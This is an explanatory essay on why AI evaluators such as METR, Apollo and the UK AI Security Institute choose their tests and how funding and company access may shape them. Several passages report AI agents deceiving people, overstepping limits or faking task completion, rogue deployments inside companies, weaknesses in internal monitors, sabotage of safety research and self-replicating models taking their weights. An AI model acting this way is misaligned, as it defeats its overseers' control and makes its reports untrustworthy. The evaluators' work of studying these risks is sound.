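Evaluators' choice of tests reflects their view of the technical question more directly than their views on a slowdown, which depend heavily on what they think companies and governments will do. Testing whether a model would deceive its developer makes sense only if the model might do harm that nobody asked for. An organization that tests only whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers doesn't have to believe this, because a perfectly obedient model could help with both.

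Believing that misalignment is possible is much weaker than believing that alignment is hard. Someone who gave misalignment only a 5% chance of causing a disaster would have ample reason to test for it.

### Self-replication

The team that became METR first focused on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. Because releasing a model to see whether it spreads would be unsafe, the team divided the task into steps, such as getting money or setting up a copy on a new server, and tested which ones a model could complete.

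In its 2023 explanation of responsible scaling policies, METR, then called ARC Evals, imagined that a model that could do all of this might spread as computer worms, which could grow to millions of copies and commit cybercrime on a scale no criminal can manage now. With even a few human helpers, such systems might be impractical to shut down. The main protection would be security good enough to keep anyone, potentially including the model itself, from taking the model's weights. A developer without that security could confine the model to an extremely secure setting, pause development, or both. In the longer run, people might use other capable AI systems to keep self-copying ones in check, but they would need high confidence that the systems they used were aligned.

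In most of this account, people cause the harm. ARC Evals named rogue states and terrorist groups as the ones who might release the worms, and mentioned a model taking its own weights only in passing. A reader who thought alignment was easy could accept nearly all of this, so testing for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is weaker evidence of worry about misalignment than it sounds.

A comment under Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* gives another reason to test for ARA. The commenter, who may have been Christiano himself, had recommended the test because ARA seemed "likely to be easier than almost anything catastrophic", such as an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself extremely fast), superhuman weapons research, or organizing a revolution or coup. The commenter thought that by the time a model could copy itself, there would be a meaningful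 probability of catastrophe unless testers had much more comprehensive evaluations.

By this reasoning, if everything an AI could do on its own to cause a catastrophe takes more ability than ARA, a model that fails a reliable ARA test can't do any of it, and testers don't have to examine each possibility separately. The test is then useful even if self-copying itself would do little damage. But it doesn't rule out misuse by people, because a model that can't copy itself might still guide a user through growing a pathogen. ARA is a good general warning sign mainly for someone who worries about what AI might do without a human directing it, so the commenter's reason is better evidence of concern about misalignment than the story about worms is.

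The commenter also worried that most audiences would find ARA improbable and rather like science fiction, while hacking sounded like a much more realistic danger. Anyone choosing which danger to test for by its appeal to governments would presumably have started with hacking.

Developers came to want tests for self-replication, and several committed to them in July 2023 in pledges the White House announced. But ARC Evals had already published its evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude that March, and the commenter thought ARC might have helped make ARA so prominent. If evaluators helped create the demand for these tests, that demand can't explain why they first chose to test for self-replication.

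### Automated AI research

METR now puts more emphasis on AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Testers can give a model pieces of this work, such as improving a training program, or study a developer from the inside to see whether its own models are speeding up its research and engineering.

A clear positive result would mean that each generation of models speeds up AI research enough to bring the next one sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate take only months. Safeguards that were adequate for one model might then be inadequate for its successor before anyone had finished testing them. ARC Evals had suggested an indefinite pause if models gained this ability or certain others, but it thought very good security could make ARA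 manageable for a time.

### How long a task a model can do

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, mostly covers the kind of work that AI research requires. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because scores on ordinary AI tests have no clear meaning outside the test. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

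METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

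For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR found a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If we set *b* to 1 for simplicity, GPT-5 would have an 80% chance of completing a 34-minute task and a 20% chance of completing one that takes a person about nine hours. The curve doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

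Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent could replace an experienced employee for two hours. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, and the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while most jobs are messier.

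Horizons grew quickly after GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a result METR's David Rein discussed in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR didn't take that number literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take a person. When a model completes almost everything, testers also have too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

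In November METR published a new set of tests for abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

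Other researchers question what the horizon measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

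In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon measure with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says its tasks are cleaner than paid work, so the gap is mostly evidence against treating the horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

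### Rogue agents inside AI companies

By 2026 METR was asking about more than models' abilities. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access the companies had agreed to give. It asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. This resembles ARA, except that the agents would use their own developer's computers.

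METR's *Progress Report* (2026) separately examines what AI agents can do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. To study ability, METR used six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies use their agents. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

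To assess agents' motives, METR relied mainly on recorded incidents, including some that companies had reported privately, and on agents' cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

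METR's findings on safeguards were also mixed. The most advanced models worked through hard problems in ordinary language, so people and other programs could read their reasoning and would probably notice a plan to cause harm. Monitoring systems had caught a lot of bad behaviour, but the systems varied in quality. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company found serious weaknesses, though METR thought current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

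METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The Frontier Risk Report investigates models' motives, which someone who trusted every model's intentions would have no reason to do. It is therefore much stronger evidence that METR takes misalignment seriously than METR's ARA tests were. It is still poor evidence that METR's staff think alignment is too hard. They found agents that cheat to complete their assignments but none that pursue power for its own sake. The cheating could be an early form of the danger or a bad habit that better training might remove, so the finding is compatible with both pessimism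 and optimism about alignment.

The change of subject also fits Barnes's remark in 2024 that METR would test whatever the case for safety most depended on. By late 2025 METR had begun measuring how well automated monitors work, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it announced plans to start on safety cases based on alignment, which are structured arguments that a system is safe because of what it is trying to do. An organization that tested only what it already knew how to test would have had less reason to change subjects.

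### Faster research at Anthropic

In METR's next large study, a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staffing, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), reports that a team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further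 acceleration over the next year.

The result depends on how the team analysed the test scores. Different methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Readers also can't check most of the evidence the team found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", as it explained in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

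If the estimate of two is right, Anthropic's researchers are getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra, who didn't work on the study, showed why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because developers find better methods and because they use more computing power. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods have to improve three times as fast:

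0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. She allowed for the pace to become two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. She then raised her guess to about ten times as much, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

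Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold for this danger. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

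The assessment matters a great deal to anyone forecasting AI, but it measures how much time researchers have and not how hard alignment is.

### What the other organizations test

METR currently wants evidence on alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, its proposal for how developers should work with it. To assess alignment, METR would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have hidden signs of something worse. The second question is close to Habryka's 2023 objection that training might only teach models to look safe.

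Scheming, the main danger Apollo tests for, depends even more directly on misalignment, since a model whose goals match its developers' has no reason to scheme. A tester might give a model a goal that conflicts with its developer's and a chance to deceive the developer, then see what it does.

The British institute covers both misuse and misalignment, while the American center lists only hacking, weapons and foreign systems. Both governments have changed their emphasis since 2025, so these lists may reflect political priorities more than what the staff believe.

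| Organization | Published targets | Would the tests make sense if every model were aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | ARA | Yes, because criminals or states could release a self-copying model |
| METR, 2026 | Alignment, control and AI research acceleration | Only those of acceleration |
| Apollo | Scheming | No |
| British institute | Cyberattacks and other dangerous abilities, with research on alignment and control | Yes for dangerous abilities, no for alignment and control |
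| American center | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign systems | Yes |

The absence of tests for a danger can be stronger evidence of a group's motive than their presence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of difficulty-driven groups and 60% of opportunity-driven groups would test for misalignment. The second figure is high because many people who see an opportunity in evaluation also worry about misalignment. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a group is difficulty-driven should become 60% confident if it tests for misalignment. If it doesn't, her confidence should fall to 20%, because only 10% of difficulty-driven groups would omit those tests, compared with 40% of opportunity-driven groups.

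By that reasoning, the American center's list counts against the difficulty explanation more strongly than Apollo's counts for it. But the numbers apply only to groups that choose their own targets, and the center's staff mostly can't. The government wrote their list, so it is better evidence about the government than about the staff.

### Other reasons for the same targets

Convenience could explain part of METR's list. Programs can check software tasks automatically, so it is easy to score the tasks thousands of times. AI systems would also have to do such tasks to automate AI research. As long as both reasons led to the same tests, an observer couldn't tell which one had guided METR.

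In 2026, the dangers worth testing for diverged from what was easy to measure. METR could have extended its popular time-horizon chart with only longer programming problems, but it also added tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as designing evaluations, which its own staff had to judge. For the Frontier Risk Report, it investigated real incidents instead of relying on artificial demonstrations, which are easier to produce on request. These decisions are modest evidence that METR tries to test for what is dangerous even when that makes measurement harder. They fit evaluators motivated by the difficulty of alignment well, but conscientious evaluators motivated by opportunity would have made them too.

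Evaluators may also choose a danger because few others test for it. Two governments test whether AI helps people make weapons or hack computers, so a small nonprofit can add more by testing for something else, even if its staff consider all these dangers equally serious. METR had an unusual opportunity when four competing companies gave it access to their internal models, because hardly anyone else outside the companies could have compared them.

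Developers also wanted some of these tests, or at least accepted them. METR lists 15 model evaluations and carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The three done without company involvement were all of Chinese models. METR says developers themselves have identified automating AI research as a key ability to monitor. A group that simply followed its partners' interests might therefore also have chosen to test for this ability, though the partners had much less to gain from an investigation into whether their own agents would go rogue.

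METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, which surprised Mowshowitz, so the study of Anthropic doesn't look like a search for a conclusion METR had already reached. Its staff apparently considered the question important before they knew the answer would be alarming.

Faster AI progress is alarming even to someone who thinks alignment is moderately easy. Suppose alignment needs two more years of research, and dangerous systems are four years away at the old pace. If AI progress doubles in speed, the systems arrive just as the research ends, and if it triples, they arrive eight months too early. An evaluator who was comfortable a year ago now has the same reason to want warnings and limits as one who measures because alignment is hard, even though alignment hasn't become harder.

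AI might speed up alignment research as much as capability research, as Barnes has long hoped. METR's November results give reason to doubt this, because models improved fastest where a program could check their work. Developers can often measure whether a change makes a model more capable, but they have to rely much more on judgment to tell whether it makes the model trustworthy in situations nobody has tested. If models remain weaker at judgment, they will speed up capability work more than alignment work.

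Evaluators also have reasons to watch for automation that are unrelated to misalignment. METR cites the effects of such rapid progress on national security and society. A company or country that gained a lead of several years in a few months could misuse an obedient system, and governments would have little time to prepare for new weapons. Evaluators would still want to know how fast Anthropic is moving, whether they think alignment needs two more years, 20 more years or none.

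## Who pays the evaluators

Testing the most advanced models takes money and computing power, and whoever supplies them may influence which tests an organization runs. Leaders who chose measurement because they think alignment is hard probably started before there was much money in it, and later turned down income that might limit what they could test or publish. Those who saw an opportunity probably started or expanded when money appeared, and their work probably follows the interests of whoever pays.

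Expansion after a large grant is nearly useless as evidence of an organization's motives, because leaders would hire more people once they could pay them, whether they work on measurement because alignment is hard or because they see an opportunity. When the organization started and what money it has turned down are better evidence.

### METR's income

In 2022, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, apparently recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Barnes's team was starting out. ARC was then doing alignment theory as well as testing.

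METR counts a grant through the Audacious Project as its first funding on an institutional scale. The project is a group of donors based at TED, the conference organization. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the donors raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institution RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, to test whether models can act as autonomous agents and to help companies and governments run such tests. RAND's share of the testing mainly covers how people might misuse AI.

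METR announced the grant in October 2024, more than two years after Barnes left OpenAI. She can't have left for money on this scale that was already on offer, although she might have expected it to come. The delay isn't evidence against opportunity as a motive in general, because we would also expect a neglected field to be short of money.

In 2024 the Audacious Project, whose donors include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, chose METR along with projects such as the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina. Donors who compare projects this different don't need a view on alignment. A test for dangerous abilities is fairly easy to explain to them, while ARC's theoretical problems would be much harder. If that helped METR get the grant, measurement was easier to fund than alignment theory, which is consistent with the opportunity explanation.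 But the grant came too late to explain why the team started measuring, so it mostly helps explain how METR grew.

In late 2025, METR told donors that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or about $15 million altogether. That one-year total is almost as much as METR's whole share of the Audacious Project grant.

METR also thanks Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, several pooled funds and the British institute, among others. A small share of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR was already studying that risk, so the contract doesn't show whether it chose the subject because there was demand for it.

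METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and companies usually charge by the token for using their models.

### Donations from people who work on AI

In 2025 METR accepted donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now excludes donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", so an employee also cannot have someone else send the money.

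METR banned gifts from AI company employees some time after its 2025 fundraising appeal, as it was moving from testing single models to publishing assessments of whole companies. Such gifts look worse when the report is about the donor's employer. The ban could cost METR a lot of money, since the old limit would have let these employees supply almost half of its budget, and many of them are both worried about AI and well paid.

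Barnes had taken a similar step herself. She sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's written test for conflicts of interest that remain. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and what the person involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading all of this. METR says that if it can't remove a conflict, it discloses it in the relevant report.

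### Evaluators that charge

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, as it explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to develop like larger, established industries, in which evaluators expect to earn a living from their work.

Apollo sets conditions to protect its independence. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result or the work would misrepresent its research. Anyone with a financial interest in an organization does not take part in evaluating it. Apollo also refuses other grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so OpenAI, for example, could pay for a test but couldn't buy part of Apollo.

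The ban on investments became more important two months later, when Apollo converted to a public benefit corporation. The published rules don't mention sales of Watcher, Apollo's monitoring tool. A developer could therefore buy Watcher while Apollo was evaluating its models, and Apollo could lose both contracts over an unfavorable evaluation.

Apollo's fees are slight evidence for the opportunity explanation, because they show that it wanted paying customers and found them. But a group whose leaders have little hope of solving alignment also has to pay its staff, and fees can keep it from depending on a few donors.

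Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress and builds tests of AI ability, is funded by large donations and paid work. Its biggest supporter by far is Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from the foundation since June 2022, totaling about $47.8 million, or about 96% of all listed donations with a stated amount. The latest grant, in October 2026, was $22.7 million.

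Epoch's collaborators and clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the European AI Office, the British science and technology department, and METR, with which Epoch worked on a software engineering benchmark. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidize its partners. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

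Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares within a diversified portfolio. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise, and Epoch will have more to spend when it thinks its work matters most. The reasoning is sensible, but the shares give Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures, the kind of interest Barnes sold her shares to avoid.

| | METR | Apollo | Epoch AI |
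|---|---|---|---|
| Work for AI companies | No fees, but free use of models | Fees at market rates | Fees comparable to consultants' or higher |
| Main published restriction | No donations from employees of leading AI companies | No grants or investments from organizations it evaluates | Editorial independence over published work |
| Other source of possible influence | Donors and companies that grant access | Customers and, since 2026, investors | One foundation that gives most of the donations |

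Epoch says that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that it is neutral as an organization. Coefficient Giving, which has a program on the risks of advanced AI, funds its measurements. A donor can therefore support measurement because she fears AI, even if the people doing the measuring don't share a view of the danger. Epoch's budget is at best evidence about Coefficient Giving's beliefs rather than about alignment itself.

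### Free access as payment

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) criticizes METR for refusing the companies' cash but accepting their main product, tokens worth millions of dollars, which saves METR money it would otherwise have to find. SE Gyges is sure that METR would never resell the tokens and says its position on them may be ethically reasonable, but denies that it makes METR independent. METR acknowledged in its 2025 appeal that it wasn't immune from conflicting incentives, and gave free access as one example.

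If a company stopped supplying free tokens, METR could buy them at the ordinary price, at least for models that are on sale. But ordinary customers can't buy access to an unreleased model or interviews with the people who trained it, so METR needs the company's permission for both. A METR staff member has argued that companies' reluctance to share access and information limits outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity does.

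Permission to use a company's internal models can work like a payment. Suppose this access is worth $5 million a year to an evaluator, and publishing an embarrassing finding would raise her chance of losing it from 5% to 25%. The expected cost of publishing is 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. She has the same financial reason to keep quiet as if the company had offered her $1 million, even though nobody has offered or threatened anything.

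The strength of this pressure depends on what each side could do without the other. METR has tested a few models without their developers' involvement, so it could keep operating if it lost permission, but it couldn't have produced the Frontier Risk Report without developers' involvement.

Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the Frontier Risk Report, says METR received technical access to the four participating companies' models and reviewed private information about the models' abilities, alignment and controls. It says METR then wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one. In late 2025, METR had said it planned to combine assessments of individual developers into a public assessment of the industry.

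METR can't compel anyone to take part, so it needed terms that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI would all accept. Private reports probably made that easier, since a company could get detailed criticism without all of it becoming public. But the public may have learned less about how the companies compare. An evaluator who wanted to warn the world might well accept that limit to gain access to all four companies, and so might one who wanted them to take part in the next report.

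METR has since gained closer access to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes how Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish the results of its assessments, and mentions work with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and early talks with several more. The more evaluators Anthropic can choose from, the less it would lose by dropping one that annoyed it, though dropping METR so soon after a public announcement would be embarrassing.

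In return, the terms of METR's study of research at Anthropic let the company remove any private information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, say whether its findings depended significantly on that material, and freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR described what was missing as well as it could, partly in a table. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on METR's word.

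METR published its companion review, which included the unwelcome finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement about access. That is some evidence that access hasn't silenced METR, though outsiders can't tell what else it might have said if it had no access to protect. Amodei had compared evaluators working inside AI companies, such as METR, to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator, and no single report can answer that objection. SE Gyges calls the comparison a malicious lie and considers METR complicit for not correcting it.

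Anthropic also pays some of its evaluators in money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. A firm of Accenture's size has many other customers and could presumably survive losing Anthropic.

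Accenture is a useful comparison for the older groups. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and it entered this work when a leading developer was ready to put up $1 billion. Few people would think it did so because it expects alignment research to fail. Barnes started when hardly anyone was paying for evaluations, so the timing is stronger evidence for METR than for Accenture that the group measures because alignment is hard. The evidence would be stronger still if the only other possible motive were money, but a founder can also be drawn to a neglected job that badly needs doing.

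### What donors can steer

An evaluator that takes no money from companies usually depends on philanthropists. Many funders of AI safety work belong to or sympathize with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the top AI companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to both effective altruism and the companies.

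Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are personal. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that September. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. People in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small field, and that former employees of the companies are well qualified to test their models.

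Bak-Coleman thinks this misses the point. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell paid, through a charity, for the groups that judged oil companies. He also uses METR's own test, asking whether knowing about these links would make a reasonable outsider trust an assessment materially less. He expects some to object that particular donors have given their shares away or that former employees have sold theirs, but says the structure would still make it hard for the public to trust the evaluators.

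SE Gyges notes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic and that its former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. SE Gyges also writes that METR received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded, and suspects a tacit understanding that METR would get the money, but admits this is impossible to prove. The grant note copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a gift of $10 million over three years to RAND for its work on Canary, a joint project with METR. The suspicion therefore isn't absurd, but the note doesn't mention any payment to METR.

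These critics worry that donors could push evaluators in opposite directions. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who believes that AI could kill everyone might prefer an alarming one, or at least prefer to fund people who look for alarming things.

The second kind of influence is the bigger problem for anyone trying to learn about alignment from evaluators' choices, because it can operate without changing any evaluator's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people propose new testing groups. Half want to test for loss of control and half for something else, and none of them has any particular view of how hard alignment is. If worried donors fund 60% of the first half and 20% of the second, 30 groups will test for loss of control and 10 will test for something else. Three-quarters of the funded groups will then study the danger that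 pessimists about alignment fear most, and an observer might mistake the donors' opinion for the founders'.

Having donors as varied as METR's weakens this effect. Whatever its rules about editorial independence, Epoch has much less protection if Coefficient Giving changes its mind.

### What turning down money reveals

METR makes a real sacrifice by refusing money from AI companies, since Apollo and Epoch have shown that these companies will pay for such work. But the refusal also gives METR a selling point with other funders. It tells possible donors that it keeps its evaluations trustworthy by relying on "a wide range of independent donors".

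More importantly, both kinds of leader give up about the same by refusing company money. Both also need people to believe them, whether they want their warnings to stop a dangerous project or went into evaluation because the world lacked a credible tester. If half of difficulty-driven groups and 40% of opportunity-driven groups would refuse company money, again with invented numbers, learning of a refusal raises an observer's confidence that a group is driven by difficulty from 50% to 56%. Learning that a group charges fees instead lowers it to 45%, so fees are about as weak a sign in the other direction.

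A group's refusal of money that conflicted with its strategy would be much better evidence. For example, a donor might offer to double a group's budget if it stops testing whether AI systems can escape human control and tests only whether they help people make weapons. The money is clean and the work is useful, so a leader driven by opportunity has good reason to accept, but a leader who measures because she thinks alignment is hard would be giving up her organization's purpose.

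METR's ban on employee donations and Apollo's ban on investments may lose both groups money, but they aren't rules of this kind, because they restrict who pays. Under them, either group could accept a grant from an unobjectionable donor who wanted completely different tests. Epoch comes closer, because it asks whether a proposed project addresses questions it considers important. But those questions are about where AI is going, and Epoch would ask them even if alignment were easy.

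Private donors can attach such conditions, and groups can refuse them, without outsiders hearing about it. Governments usually have to announce what they want. METR takes money from the British institute and the European AI Office, and the two government institutes get almost all their money from public budgets. A public change in official priorities can therefore put evaluators in much the same position as the imaginary donor's offer would.

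## How evaluators responded when governments turned from safety to security

Britain and the United States both changed their official priorities in 2025. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the US Commerce Department removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June. Alignment was as hard after these announcements as before, so comparing what evaluators did before and after can help show whether they were responding to government priorities or to the difficulty of alignment.

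The difficulty explanation predicts that evaluators kept studying misalignment, while the opportunity explanation predicts that they moved towards weapons, hacking and crime. But this comparison works only if the governments stopped wanting work on misalignment, and the British government never entirely stopped wanting it.

### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications" (Kyle, 2025). His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling in other ways. He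 had set up a team at the institute to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any source.

All of those examples involve people misusing AI. But at the end of the letter, Kyle cited an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He wrote that Britain must not ignore those risks.

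So the institute was still allowed to work on misalignment. Kyle did drop bias, but that tells us little about either explanation, because someone can worry a great deal about alignment without studying whether a hiring program treats women fairly. The renaming added to the institute's work without removing misalignment from it, so it is a weaker test of motive than the new name suggests.

### What the institute worked on afterwards

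The institute's blog gives a rough picture of its work before and after it was renamed. In May 2024 it was testing models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, what they could do as agents, and how well their safeguards held up. That August it also announced work on safety cases about loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from before the renaming. Judging by titles and summaries, only one or two of them are mainly about loss of control, misalignment or the automation of AI research, compared with about 18 (roughly a quarter) of the 70 or so posts from the renaming until October 2026.

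In spring 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. That October it released software for experiments on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and tried to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* still covers autonomy alongside hacking, chemistry and biology. On software tasks that take a person an hour, models could succeed more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

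The institute also did what Kyle had asked. It studied how criminals might use AI, worked on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, and developed a way to measure how much models help with fraud.

Some of the growth in misalignment work probably has nothing to do with the renaming. The institute published a paper on control in April 2025, two months after the renaming, and must have started it before the renaming. Models also became better agents. In 2024 there was less reason to ask whether a model would sabotage a research project, because few models could have carried out the project.

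The institute also grew, from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by August 2026, though some of them may have arrived before the renaming. With that much growth, it could add a crime team and a control team without closing anything. It moved towards the government's new priorities, as the opportunity explanation predicts, and kept working on misalignment, as the difficulty explanation predicts. A budget cut would have been better evidence because it would have forced the institute to choose between the two.

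### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which Kyle's letter hadn't asked for. The project is a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment and control, and it began with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in all of 2024.

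The institute's previous grant program was much smaller. It opened in October 2024, before the renaming, and offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society more resilient to AI. The institute chose 20 recipients, so the program cost at most £4 million. The institute's spending on outside research therefore moved towards alignment after the government started talking about security.

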